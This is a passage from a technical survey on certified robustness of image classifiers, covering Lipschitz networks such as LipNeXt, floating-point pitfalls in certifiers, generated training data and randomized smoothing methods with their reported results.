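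Tobler and colleagues replace the power method with Gram iteration, which approaches the spectral norm from above. Gram iteration repeatedly replaces the matrix M with MᵀM, which squares all the stretch factors, so the largest soon dominates. After n rounds, it takes the square root of the sum of the resulting matrix's squared entries, which is never below that matrix's spectral norm, and then takes the 2ⁿ-th root. The table shows both methods on a matrix that doubles one value and leaves another unchanged, so its norm is 2. The power method starts from a vector with two equal entries.

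| Rounds | Power method | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.581 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.955 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 2.001 |

Their certifier uses exact fractions to avoid rounding, and they proved its code correct with the program verifier Dafny, assuming a few standard mathematical facts. With these safer bounds, it certified 95.74% of answers on a GloRo-trained MNIST network at radius 0.3, compared with 95.76% for GloRo's own code. But it handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms. On CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255, its certified accuracy was 35.95%, about half that of LiResNet.

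A certifier that uses exact arithmetic can still issue false certificates if the network itself rounds. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for false certificates from the verified certifier when networks run in the usual 32-bit arithmetic. For normally trained networks, Murray found false certificates only at radii of about 0.000002 or less, and a search among test images at the standard radii found none. Murray then added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and subtracted its effect in the output layer. These changes cancel almost perfectly in exact arithmetic, but 32-bit numbers near one million are 0.06 apart, so the subtraction leaves large rounding errors. The network kept an accuracy of 98.33%, but Murray found false certificates for 24 test images at radius 0.3. A similar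 change to the CIFAR-10 network produced 370 false certificates, 7.9% of that network's certificates.

The remedy is to bound the rounding error over the whole ball and require the margin to exceed that bound as well. This lowered certified accuracy by at most 3.6 points on five of six networks. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 35.95% to 16.96%, though measuring the network's actual rounding errors in advance raised it to 27.52%. In 64-bit arithmetic, the extra check did not lower certified accuracy. Murray also computes the spectral norms in 64-bit arithmetic while strictly accounting for rounding, which takes 20 seconds for the CIFAR-10 network instead of tens of hours.

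Most verifiers for ReLU networks also ignore rounding errors and treat the network's computations as exact. These include α,β-CROWN, the branch-and-bound verifier that certified the AD-CERT networks. Earlier researchers had already used rounding errors to obtain false proofs from complete verifiers.

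## LipNeXt and generated data: Lipschitz networks on ImageNet

A Lipschitz certificate takes a single evaluation of the network, so it should suit large networks and datasets better than branch and bound. Until recently, however, making Lipschitz networks larger did little to raise their certified accuracy. Among the Tiny ImageNet results that Hu and colleagues collected, an SLL network with 1.1 billion weights certified 23.2% of images at ℓ2 radius 36/255, while a network of another type with 39 million weights certified 24.7%. Results have since improved because an architecture called LipNeXt makes much larger networks practical to train and, separately, because artificially generated images provide more training data.

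### Why size had stopped helping

Hu and colleagues, who developed LipNeXt, mainly blame the computation that orthogonal layers need. Each training step has to apply a Cayley or BRO layer's formula again and pass the gradient back through it. The convolutional versions also use Fourier transforms, which produce complex numbers. Hu and colleagues report that current software handles these about as slowly as 64-bit arithmetic, so these networks gain little from processors built for low precision.

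LiResNet, from *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023), avoids these formulas by estimating each block's Lipschitz constant with the power method and penalising the product of the estimates. But on ImageNet its calculations sometimes overflowed in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that speeds up training, so Hu and colleagues had to train it in 32-bit arithmetic.

The other obstacle is underfitting, where a network fits even its training data poorly. Hu, Leino and colleagues (2024) observe in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* that the best Lipschitz networks tend to underfit rather than overfit. If so, they need more capacity, which the slow layers make hard to add.

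### How LipNeXt works

LipNeXt's optimiser keeps each weight matrix W orthogonal by multiplying it by exp(A), where A is an antisymmetric matrix computed from the gradient. An exact matrix exponential is slow to compute, but large networks train with small learning rates, so A is usually small and the first few terms of the series are enough:

exp(A) ≈ I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + A⁴/24

The optimiser chooses how to compute the exponential of A based on A's Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the norm is below 0.05, it cuts off the power series after the A²/2 term. It cuts off after A³/6 if the norm is below 0.25, and after A⁴/24 if it is below 1. For larger norms, it computes the full exponential.

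Stopping the series early leaves W slightly non-orthogonal. With terms up to A²/2, one step can stretch a vector by a factor of up to 1.0000002. This could add up over hundreds of thousands of steps, and any stretch factor above 1 breaks the Lipschitz limit. At the end of each epoch, the optimiser therefore replaces W with the nearest orthogonal matrix, which resets all its stretch factors to 1.

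A second stabiliser, Lookahead, regularly moves the weights halfway back to where they were several steps earlier. The average of two orthogonal matrices is rarely orthogonal. For example, averaging a half-turn with no rotation gives a matrix of zeros. LipNeXt therefore adds up the matrices A from those steps, returns to the old weights and applies the exponential of half the sum.

LipNeXt uses shifts instead of convolutions to let neighbouring pixels influence each other. Each position in the image holds a list of channel values. One sixteenth of the channels move one position to the left, equal shares move right, up and down, and the rest stay in place. Values that leave at one edge re-enter at the opposite edge. Shifting only rearranges the values, so it preserves distances exactly and has no weights to learn.

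A theorem motivates this choice. If a convolution acts on a single channel, wraps around at the edges and preserves every distance, its filter must have exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1, so it can only shift the image and perhaps flip the sign. The one-dimensional case shows why. A distance-preserving filter must be at right angles to every shifted copy of itself. If it had several non-zero weights, one could shift the copy until only the two end weights overlapped, and their product would have to be zero, though neither weight is zero.

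The published proof has a gap, and the theorem fails when the filter is as wide as the image. For example, on a ring of three pixels, a filter with weights 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3 preserves all distances without being a shift. For a 3 by 3 filter, the theorem holds if the image is at least five pixels wide and high. The theorem does not cover convolutions that mix channels, which can be orthogonal without being shifts, as in Cayley and BRO layers.

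A LipNeXt block combines these parts as follows:

1. It adds a learned number for each position to all the channels there, so that the network can tell positions apart despite the wrap-around.
2. It multiplies the channels at each position by an orthogonal matrix R.
3. It shifts a quarter of the resulting channels.
4. It multiplies by Rᵀ, which reverses R, then by a second orthogonal matrix M, and adds a bias.
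5. It applies β-Abs, which takes the absolute value of a share β of the channels and leaves the others unchanged. The default β is 0.75.

R lets each block shift a different mixture of channels. With β = 0.5, β-Abs with a rotation before and after it is equivalent to MinMax. For example, rotating the values 3 and 5 gives −2/√2 and 8/√2. Taking the absolute value of the first gives 2/√2 and 8/√2, and rotating back gives 5 and 3, as MinMax does.

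After the last block, ℓ2 pooling reduces each channel to the square root of the sum of its squared values over all positions. Averaging would also stay within the Lipschitz limit, but an average over 64 positions changes by at most 1/8 for each unit of ℓ2 change in its inputs, whereas ℓ2 pooling can change by a full unit.

Hu and colleagues trained a LipNeXt with 256 million weights on CIFAR-10 using EMMA, the loss that sets a separate offset for each rival class, and then changed one component at a time.

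| Version of LipNeXt | Clean accuracy | Certified, 36/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| No correction at the end of each epoch | 84.8% | 72.3% |
| No Lookahead | 84.4% | 72.4% |
| MinMax in place of β-Abs | 84.4% | 72.7% |
| No learned numbers for positions | 84.3% | 72.1% |
| Zeros at the edges in place of wrap-around | 84.6% | 72.6% |
| All channels shifted | 79.0% | 67.4% |
| No shifts | 62.2% | 53.6% |

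Only the shifts make a large difference. Most of the other changes cost less than a point, which could partly be chance.

### Results on ImageNet

Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for ℓ2 radii of 36/255, which is standard for Lipschitz networks, and 1, which is common in work on randomized smoothing. Both are small for a full-sized photograph. A change of length 1 spread evenly over the photograph's 150,528 values shifts each value by less than one of its 256 brightness levels. Each table cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

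| Network | Weights | Generated images | Radius 36/255 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 45.6%, 35.0% | 18.8%, 14.2% |
| LiResNet++ | 83 million | yes | 49.0%, 38.3% | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3%, 37.6% | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3%, 40.7% | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9%, 40.3% | 40.2%, 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0%, 41.2% | 41.0%, 22.4% |

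At radius 1, the larger LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 8.2 points higher than LiResNet's, and its clean accuracy is more than twice as high. However, LiResNet is the only baseline at this radius, and it has about a fortieth as many weights as the larger LipNeXt.

The gain at 36/255 is much smaller. Hu and colleagues report it as 3%, roughly the difference from LiResNet++. But BRONet trained with generated images certifies 40.7%, only half a point less than a LipNeXt with 23 times as many weights. The one-billion-weight LipNeXt certifies slightly less than that BRONet. LipNeXt's lead in clean accuracy is larger, at 4.7 points. LipNeXt used no generated images on ImageNet, so it might improve further with them.

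LipNeXt's clearest advantage is speed. On a machine with eight H100 graphics processors, an epoch takes 8.9 minutes for the one-billion-weight LipNeXt and 10.5 minutes for BRONet, which has a twelfth as many weights. Part of this speed comes from training in bfloat16, which can change a number by up to 0.4% when rounding it. Brau and colleagues warn that at reduced precision, whether the Lipschitz constant is valid depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline, not just the certification step.

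### Width and depth

To study network size more systematically, Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt on 400 randomly chosen ImageNet classes and certified it at radius 1. Each block has two square matrices as wide as the network (its number of channels), so widening the network by a factor of √2 doubles the number of weights.

| Width, with 32 layers | Clean | Certified | Depth, with width 2,048 | Clean | Certified |
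|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 40.5% | 22.9% | 8 | 30.7% | 22.4% |
| 1,456 | 43.5% | 24.5% | 16 | 43.5% | 24.7% |
| 2,048 | 45.8% | 26.2% | 32 | 45.8% | 26.2% |
| 2,896 | 48.5% | 28.2% | 64 | 47.0% | 26.9% |
| 4,096 | 51.7% | 30.0% | 128 | 47.5% | 26.8% |

Each time the number of weights is doubled by widening the network, certified accuracy rises by 1.6 to 2.0 points, with no sign of slowing. Extra depth helps less each time, and certified accuracy stops rising after 64 layers. With one billion weights in total, 32 layers worked best, although all five combinations of width and depth were within 1.4 points of each other.

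On all 1,000 classes, doubling the network from one to two billion weights raised certified accuracy at radius 1 by 1.3 points. If each further doubling added the same amount, reaching 30% would take more than 100 billion weights.

### Generated images

On CIFAR-10, by contrast, a larger LipNeXt is not better in every respect until it has more data.

| Network | Weights | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
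|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

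Without generated images, quadrupling the weights raises clean accuracy by 3.5 points but lowers certified accuracy at 108/255 by 2.6. Among networks trained with generated images, the largest is best in every column. Its clean accuracy is slightly above the 91.27% that CNN7 reaches with ordinary training on the original images. Generated images raise the 256-million-weight LipNeXt's certified accuracy at 108/255 by 11.6 points, far more than any change in size does.

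The generated images come from a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into pictures like those in its training set. Prach and Lampert (2024) point out in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* that the researchers who produced this set filtered it with a model trained on 940 million images, so the training data may contain some information from outside CIFAR-10.

Hu and colleagues attribute the drop at larger radii to robust overfitting, in which a network becomes robust on its training images but not on new ones, and they blame the small dataset. Dataset size can't be the whole explanation, because CIFAR-100 has just as many images and the larger LipNeXt did better there at every radius. Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data*, saw little robust overfitting in other Lipschitz networks,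 whose certified accuracy at the end of training was always within half a percentage point of its peak. This does not rule out overfitting in a network as large as LipNeXt.

Altstidl and colleagues ran the most careful test of generated data. They used images from a diffusion model trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set, and varied the number of images from 50,000 to 10 million. Each epoch still had 50,000 images, 30% real and 70% generated, so the extra data did not lengthen an epoch. They tested two architectures for each norm. The table gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, for the best amount of generated data.

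| Radius | Network | Original images only | With generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, 36/255 | LOT | 76.62%, 64.39% | 81.42%, 69.05% |
| ℓ2, 36/255 | LiResNet | 79.33%, 65.21% | 80.28%, 68.12% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ∞-distance net | 57.19%, 34.00% | 62.02%, 37.53% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | SortNet, with dropout | 53.38%, 39.72% | 53.29%, 41.32% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | SortNet, without dropout | 54.81%, 36.50% | 54.75%, 41.78% |

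SortNet uses dropout, which randomly omits values during training to limit overfitting. Without dropout, training with generated images raises certified accuracy by 5.3 points, but much of this gain only replaces what dropout had provided. The gain over the best SortNet trained on the original images is 2.1 points.

Using more than a million generated images barely raised certified accuracy further. For the LOT network, it was 68.93% with one million, 69.05% with five million and 69.03% with ten million. By contrast, earlier work on adversarial training had found gains of about 2.5 points between one million and 100 million images. Altstidl and colleagues found that certified accuracy rose most where generated data most narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy. Once that gap has closed, more data can help little, and only longer training, a larger network or a better method will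 bring further gains.

Generated data failed with MTL-IBP, the interval-based method that mixes an attack's loss with an interval loss. At ℓ∞ radius 8/255, certified accuracy fell from 35% with no generated images to zero with five million, while clean accuracy rose from 54% to 95%. Altstidl and colleagues conclude that MTL-IBP cannot benefit from such data. But a clean accuracy of 95% suggests that the network had hardly any robust training. Doubling the number of epochs also delayed the collapse, raising certified accuracy with 200,000 generated images from about 21% to 33%. Both results are what one would expect if the gradual increase in ε took longer on larger datasets, so that training ended before ε reached its target. Altstidl and colleagues did not test this explanation, so whether generated data can help interval training remains open.

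### How much data robustness needs

To test the effect of having less data, Prach and Lampert trained 1-Lipschitz networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, using proportionally more epochs for smaller subsets to keep total computation the same. Each doubling of the data added about five points of certified accuracy at 36/255. More computation on the same data helped much less.

This rule can't hold indefinitely, since accuracy has a ceiling. It also overstates the value of generated images. Going from 50,000 images to a million is more than four doublings, which under the rule should add over 20 points, but Altstidl and colleagues measured gains of three to five points at this radius, and BRONet gained 7.7. Prach and Lampert also found diminishing returns when they added generated images without enlarging the network, and suggest that the images' lower quality may be partly responsible.

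Prach and Lampert also tested whether Lipschitz networks have enough capacity. Without the usual random cropping and flipping of images, a fully connected network reached almost perfect certified accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training set, even at radius 1, seven times the usual radius. It did far worse on test images, so on CIFAR-10 these networks can fit the training data robustly but fail to generalise. This contradicts the view that they simply underfit. Prach and Lampert note that a network with enough capacity for 50,000 images may still have too little for many more. That fits the results on ImageNet, where there are over a million training images and LipNeXt improves with size alone.

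Prach and Lampert construct an example that shows why robustness can need more data than accuracy. Each input has many coordinates equal to 1 or −1 and a last coordinate that is tiny. The label is an arbitrary function of the large coordinates, and it always equals the sign of the tiny one. An ordinary classifier can therefore always read the label correctly from the tiny coordinate. An attacker can erase that coordinate, so a robust classifier has to learn the arbitrary function, which amounts to memorising a table of labels. With 22 large coordinates, the table has about 4.2 million entries. A training set of 50,000 examples covers at most 1.2% of them, and the classifier can only guess the rest.

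CIFAR-10 somewhat resembles this example. Prach and Lampert split the images into 3,072 independent patterns, ordered by how much the images vary along each one. Removing the 512 strongest patterns left 2% of the variation. An ordinary network trained on what remained still classified 85% of test images correctly, but a 1-Lipschitz network certified 9%, which is no better than guessing. Real images therefore contain faint signals that help accuracy but a robust classifier can't use. The experiment does not show that the remaining signals are nearly as hard to learn as an arbitrary table.

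### Why attention resists a Lipschitz limit

Most of the largest AI models are transformers, which use attention to mix information between parts of the input, called tokens. Each token is a list of numbers. Attention scores every pair of tokens by a dot product, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and gives each token a weighted average of all the tokens. It is hard to bound how fast attention's output changes because the scores multiply tokens by each other. Softmax does not cause this difficulty, since *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that its output changes at most half as fast as its input in every ℓp norm.

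A simple case of dot-product attention has three tokens that are single numbers, 0, t and −t, and no learned matrices. The first token's scores are all 0, so its output is the plain average of the tokens, which is 0. If that token changes from 0 to a small number h, its scores with the other two become ht and −ht, and its output becomes about h(1 + 2t²)/3. The output changes 67 times as fast as the input when t is 10 and 6,667 times as fast when t is 100. This rate grows without limit as t increases, so no single Lipschitz constant covers every t.

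One remedy is to replace the dot product with the negative squared distance between tokens. According to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), this gives a bound that does not depend on the size of the tokens but still grows with their number. Another remedy is to limit the size of the tokens. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) proves that a form of attention is 1-Lipschitz if all its inputs have norm 1.

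Layer normalisation and skip connections cause problems too. Layer normalisation divides each token by the spread of its values, so it can magnify a change without limit as that spread approaches zero. A skip connection around a layer with a Lipschitz constant of 1 raises the bound to 2, so a transformer with 24 such connections has a bound of 2²⁴, or about 17 million. Taking a weighted average of the layer's input and output, instead of their sum, keeps the bound at 1. LipsFormer, a 2023 design intended for stable training rather than certification, keeps the sum but gives the layer's output a small weight, so the bound grows more slowly. It also replaces the normalisation and the dot product.

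A few researchers have tried to certify transformers. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) cites LipShiFT, a shift-based vision transformer from 2025, and another design with 1-Lipschitz attention. But in their October 2026 tutorial, Brau and colleagues say they know of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. LipNeXt alternates between mixing positions and mixing channels, as transformers do, but its shifts move the same channels by the same distance for every image, whereas what attention combines depends on the image.

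## Training classifiers for randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing runs a network on many noisy copies of an input and takes the majority vote. It doesn't require a Lipschitz limit on the network, so it can certify transformers too. The certificate depends only on the amount of noise and the size of the majority, so training has to make the network consistently correct under heavy noise.

### From a vote to a radius

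Let f be any classifier, known here as the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns

g(x) = the class that f(x + noise) returns most often

where the noise adds an independent Gaussian number with standard deviation σ to every input value. Lecuyer and colleagues proved the first guarantee for such a classifier, and Li and colleagues improved it. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, then proved the best possible one. If f returns a class on a share p of the noisy copies, and p is above one half, then g returns that class everywhere within ℓ2 distance

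certified radius = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard Gaussian variable falls below with probability p. With σ = 0.5, a vote share of 0.90 gives a radius of 0.64, and a share of 0.99 gives 1.16.

The proof asks how many votes an attacker could possibly remove. Changing the input by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The classifier that loses the most votes is the one that returns the winning class exactly where the shift thins the cloud most, which is on the side facing away from δ. This worst case is a linear classifier with its boundary at right angles to δ, and its vote share after the shift is

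Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ )

With p = 0.90 and σ = 0.5, the predicted class keeps at least 75% of the vote after a change of length 0.3. A change of length 0.64 can reduce its share to one half, so the certified radius is 0.64.

This is the largest radius that σ and p alone can guarantee, because the linear classifier changes its answer just beyond it. For a particular network, the certified radius can still be far smaller than the true one. Cohen and colleagues construct a base classifier whose smoothed version gives the same answer for every input, although the certified radius at one input is arbitrarily close to zero.

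The result is closely related to the Lipschitz certificate. As a function of the input, σ · Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most one unit per unit of distance. In smoothing, the noise guarantees this limit, so the network's weights do not need to be constrained.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the certifier estimates it. Cohen and colleagues classify 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the most likely class, then 100,000 more to count how often the classifier predicts that class. A standard confidence interval turns the count into a lower limit on p that is wrong with probability at most 0.1%. If the limit is not above one half, the certifier abstains. Even if all 100,000 predictions agree, the limit is only about 0.99993, so no certified radius can exceed about 3.8σ with this number of copies.

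### Noise augmentation

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but a network trained without noise usually classifies noisy inputs poorly. In high dimensions, a Gaussian noise vector almost always has a length near σ√d. For an ImageNet photograph and σ = 0.5, that is about 194, while the certified radii are around 1. Noisy photographs therefore look very different from clean ones. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) shows that certified accuracy drops sharply on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet when the base network is trained only on clean images.

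Cohen and colleagues followed Lecuyer and colleagues in adding fresh Gaussian noise to every training image and minimising ordinary cross-entropy. They found that training worked best with the same σ as certification, and that too little training noise did more harm than too much. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for a 110-layer residual network.

| σ | Clean | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.5 |
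|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 22% | 14% |

The zeros come from the 3.8σ limit. More noise makes larger radii possible but hides more of the image, so clean accuracy falls from 83% to 47%. On ImageNet, it falls from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1.

### SmoothAdv: attacking the vote

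Adversarial training of the base network helps less than one might expect, because it defends single images and the certificate depends on a vote. SmoothAdv, the method of Salman and colleagues, attacks the smoothed classifier instead. If F(x) is the probability that the network gives the correct class, the attack looks for the point x′ in an ℓ2 ball around the image that maximises

−log( average of F(x′ + noise) )

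Cohen and colleagues had suggested maximising the average of −log F(x′ + noise), but found that such attacks did not work well. SmoothAdv instead maximises the negative logarithm of the average. Suppose there are two classes and three noisy copies, and the network gives the correct class probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.001 at one point and 0.45 each time at another. The average of the negative logarithms is 2.37 at the first point and 0.80 at the second, so the earlier attack selects the first, where the correct class still wins by two votes to one. The negative logarithm of the average is 0.51 at the first point and 0.80 at the second, so SmoothAdv selects the second, where the correct class loses every vote.

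For each training image, SmoothAdv works as follows:

1. It draws between one and eight noise vectors.
2. It runs up to ten attack steps on the image, estimating the average from these vectors and keeping them fixed throughout.
3. It adds the same vectors to the attacked image and trains on the resulting noisy copies with the correct label.

The certificate still comes from counting votes, not from the attack, which gives no guarantee. For each radius, Salman and colleagues took the best of a large set of CIFAR-10 networks. Certified accuracy rose from 61% to 73% at radius 0.25, from 43% to 58% at 0.5 and from 22% to 38% at 1. Extra data helped mainly at small radii. Training on ImageNet before CIFAR-10 raised certified accuracy from 73% to 80% at radius 0.25 but left it at 38% at radius 1.

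### MACER and consistency regularisation

SmoothAdv is slow because every attack step has to run the network on several noisy copies. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *MACER*, dispense with the attack and put the certified radius itself into the loss. A count of votes has no useful gradient, so they average the network's probabilities over the noisy copies instead. With p₁ as the average for the correct class and p₂ as the average for its strongest rival, the loss is

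−log p₁ + λ · (σ/2) · max(0, γ − ξ), where ξ = Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)

The radius is σξ/2, so the second term rewards a larger radius, but only for images that the smoothed network already classifies correctly. The cap γ keeps the gradients from exploding, since the slope of Φ⁻¹ grows from 2.5 at p = 0.5 to about 38 at 0.99 and about 2,500 at 0.9999. Zhai and colleagues set γ = 8, which stops the reward at a radius of 4σ, just beyond the largest radius that 100,000 votes can certify.

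Training a CIFAR-10 network on one GPU took 1.3 hours with noise augmentation, 83 hours with SmoothAdv and 62 hours with MACER. Training an ImageNet network on four GPUs took 54, 193 and 118 hours, respectively.

Consistency regularisation, which Jeong and Shin introduced in 2020, also requires no adversarial attack during training. It trains the network on noisy images and adds a penalty when predictions for different noisy copies of the same image disagree. This directly encourages a larger majority in the smoothed classifier's vote, which is taken over such copies.

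*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) compared these methods on CIFAR-10, using the original authors' networks where possible. The table reports the best result across σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for each column. It includes SmoothMix, which calibrates the smoothed classifier's confidence, and CAT-RS, which uses different losses for easy and hard images.

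| Training method | Clean | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise augmentation | 81.3% | 66.7% | 50.0% | 23.8% | 13.1% | 6.0% |
| SmoothAdv | 73.4% | 65.6% | 57.0% | 33.7% | 24.0% | 18.4% |
| MACER | 78.7% | 68.3% | 55.9% | 34.0% | 23.8% | 18.6% |
| Consistency | 75.8% | 67.4% | 57.5% | 35.9% | 22.9% | 16.6% |
| SmoothMix | 77.1% | 67.6% | 56.8% | 37.6% | 26.4% | 18.6% |
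| CAT-RS | 76.3% | 68.1% | 58.8% | 38.5% | 27.1% | 19.3% |
| Sun and colleagues | 76.6% | 69.1% | 59.3% | 38.9% | 29.0% | 20.6% |

As with interval training, tuning explains much of the apparent progress. Noise augmentation does better here than in 2019, probably in part because Sun and colleagues trained on four noisy copies of each image at once. The SmoothAdv row shows one network per σ, but Salman and colleagues' own search had already reached 58% at radius 0.5, 38% at 1 and 29% at 1.5. Those scores are within about a point of the last row, though they are somewhat optimistic because the search used the test images to choose the best network for each radius.

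### Why the average radius misleads

Many of these papers rank methods by average certified radius, the mean radius over the test set, with misclassified images counting as zero. Zhai and colleagues reported 0.556 for MACER and 0.538 for SmoothAdv at σ = 0.25. In the later comparison, SmoothAdv scored higher, with 0.544 to MACER's 0.529. Of the 13 smoothing papers that Sun and colleagues surveyed, seven claimed the state of the art based on this average alone.

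Their main objection is that the average radius gives too much weight to easy images. At σ = 1, raising an image's vote share from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 0.7 to its radius, about as much as raising another image's share from 0 to 0.76. Raising a hard image's share from 0.1 to 0.49 adds nothing to its radius.

In an extreme case, a useless classifier can have a higher average radius than an accurate one. Suppose a test set has two equally common classes and σ = 1. A classifier that always gives the same answer has unanimous votes, so with 100,000 votes it gets a radius of 3.8 on the half of the images it classifies correctly, and an average of 1.9 over the whole set. A classifier that gives the correct answer on 90% of the noisy copies of every image averages less than 1.3. The ranking also depends on the number of votes. Sun and colleagues calculate that the useless classifier has the higher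 average with 50 votes, the lower with 100 and the higher again with 200.

Real training methods show a milder form of the same bias. At σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, noise augmentation has a clean accuracy of 68.7%, while the methods with a higher average radius have between 59.3% and 65.3%. The bias also appears in the gradients. With noise augmentation, the average gradient of easy images is less than half that of hard images, but with CAT-RS it is more than four times that of hard images.

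To test whether favouring easy images is enough, Sun and colleagues modified noise augmentation to favour them explicitly. Partway through training, they discarded images with a low vote share. They then showed the network the images with the largest radii more often, and searched for noise of the usual length that caused an error. This gave the highest average radius of any method on CIFAR-10 at all three noise levels. On ImageNet, it achieved between 85% and 97% of the best published methods' gain over noise augmentation.

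In the same experiment, neglecting hard images wasn't always harmful. At σ = 0.25, discarding them raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 50.0% to 53.7% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.1 points, presumably because the network would have misclassified most of them anyway. At σ = 1, however, discarding them lowered clean accuracy by 4.7 points.

Sun and colleagues propose two replacements. When everyone certifies with the same number of votes and the same confidence, papers should report the best certified accuracy at each radius over all noise levels, as in the table above. Otherwise, they should report the whole distribution of vote shares, estimated from many noisy copies of each image. If one network has more images than another above every share from 0.5 to 1, it is better for any number of votes. However, the distributions often cross, and then this test gives no ranking, so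 someone still has to decide which radii matter.

### Denoising before classification

All of these methods train a classifier to cope with noise, but another approach removes the noise first. In 2020, Salman and others placed a denoiser, a network that estimates the clean image from a noisy one, in front of an existing classifier that had not been trained for robustness. The theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier f, so f can be the denoiser and classifier together, and the certificate needs no new proof.

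Carlini and others later used diffusion models as denoisers. Such a model trains on images of the form

√a · image + √(1 − a) · noise

for many values of a between 0 and 1. Dividing by √a gives the image plus noise with variance (1 − a)/a, which is just what smoothing produces. For noise of standard deviation σ on the model's own pixel scale, the matching value is a = 1/(1 + σ²), or 0.8 for σ = 0.5. The certifier therefore only has to multiply the noisy image by √a, and the diffusion model receives the kind of input it trained on.

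This moves most of the training to general-purpose models. Neither the diffusion model nor the classifier needs to be trained for certification, and either can be replaced when a better one appears. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that diffusion models have further improved smoothing's results. However, each of the 100,000 noisy copies now has to pass through a large denoiser as well as the classifier.

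Some training can still help, because a denoised image is an estimate and may differ systematically from the photographs used to train the classifier. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) is about this mismatch.

Other recent work tries to avoid compromising on a single σ for all images. Simply choosing σ for each input would break the proof, because the attacker's change to the input could also change σ. Sun and colleagues note that early attempts usually had this kind of flaw, though later ones are sound. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) trains a separate network to estimate the best noise level for each input. Training that network for ImageNet took eight graphics processors 63 hours, while fine-tuning the classifier took them less than an hour.

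### Time and confidence

In 2019, certifying one image took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. At that speed, the 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take 64 days on one GPU, so they certified 500, as did Salman and colleagues. With 500 images, a certified accuracy near 43% has a standard error of about two points, which is larger than most of the differences between training methods on ImageNet.

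Using the classifier without certifying it takes less computation. With 100 noisy copies, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet network needed 0.15 seconds per image. It classified 65% of images correctly and abstained on 12%, mostly images that it would have got wrong. But an attacker can make the system abstain often, because a change slightly smaller than the certified radius can leave the vote almost tied.

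The 0.1% error rate refers to the random sampling of noise, not to the share of attacks that succeed. If the estimate of p is valid, no attack within the radius can change the majority vote. If the estimate is too high, the certified radius may be too large. At most 50 such errors are expected over 50,000 certified images. Hu and colleagues object that security-critical systems cannot accept even this rate, and that lowering it takes significantly more noisy copies. But the increase is modest. With a unanimous vote, using 200,000 copies instead of 100,000 gives the same radius at an error rate of one in a million, although no number of copies brings the rate to zero.

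### High dimensions and ℓ∞ changes

Gaussian smoothing certifies an ℓ2 ball, and the largest ℓ∞ ball inside it has radius σΦ⁻¹(p)/√d. No argument from the same votes can certify a larger ℓ∞ radius, because the corners of any larger ℓ∞ ball lie outside the ℓ2 ball, where the worst-case linear classifier's prediction can change.

Smoothing still does well at small ℓ∞ radii. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255 (an ℓ2 radius of about 0.43), Salman and colleagues certified 68.2% of images with 86.2% clean accuracy, while the best interval-based network, AD-CERT, certifies 65.08% with 79.21% clean accuracy. However, AD-CERT's guarantee is deterministic, and the smoothed network almost certainly used extra training data, since the best certified accuracy without it was only 58% at the slightly larger ℓ2 radius of 0.5. At 8/255 (an ℓ2 radius of 1.74), smoothing certified about 25%, compared with 35.84% for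 AD-CERT and over 40% for SortNet.

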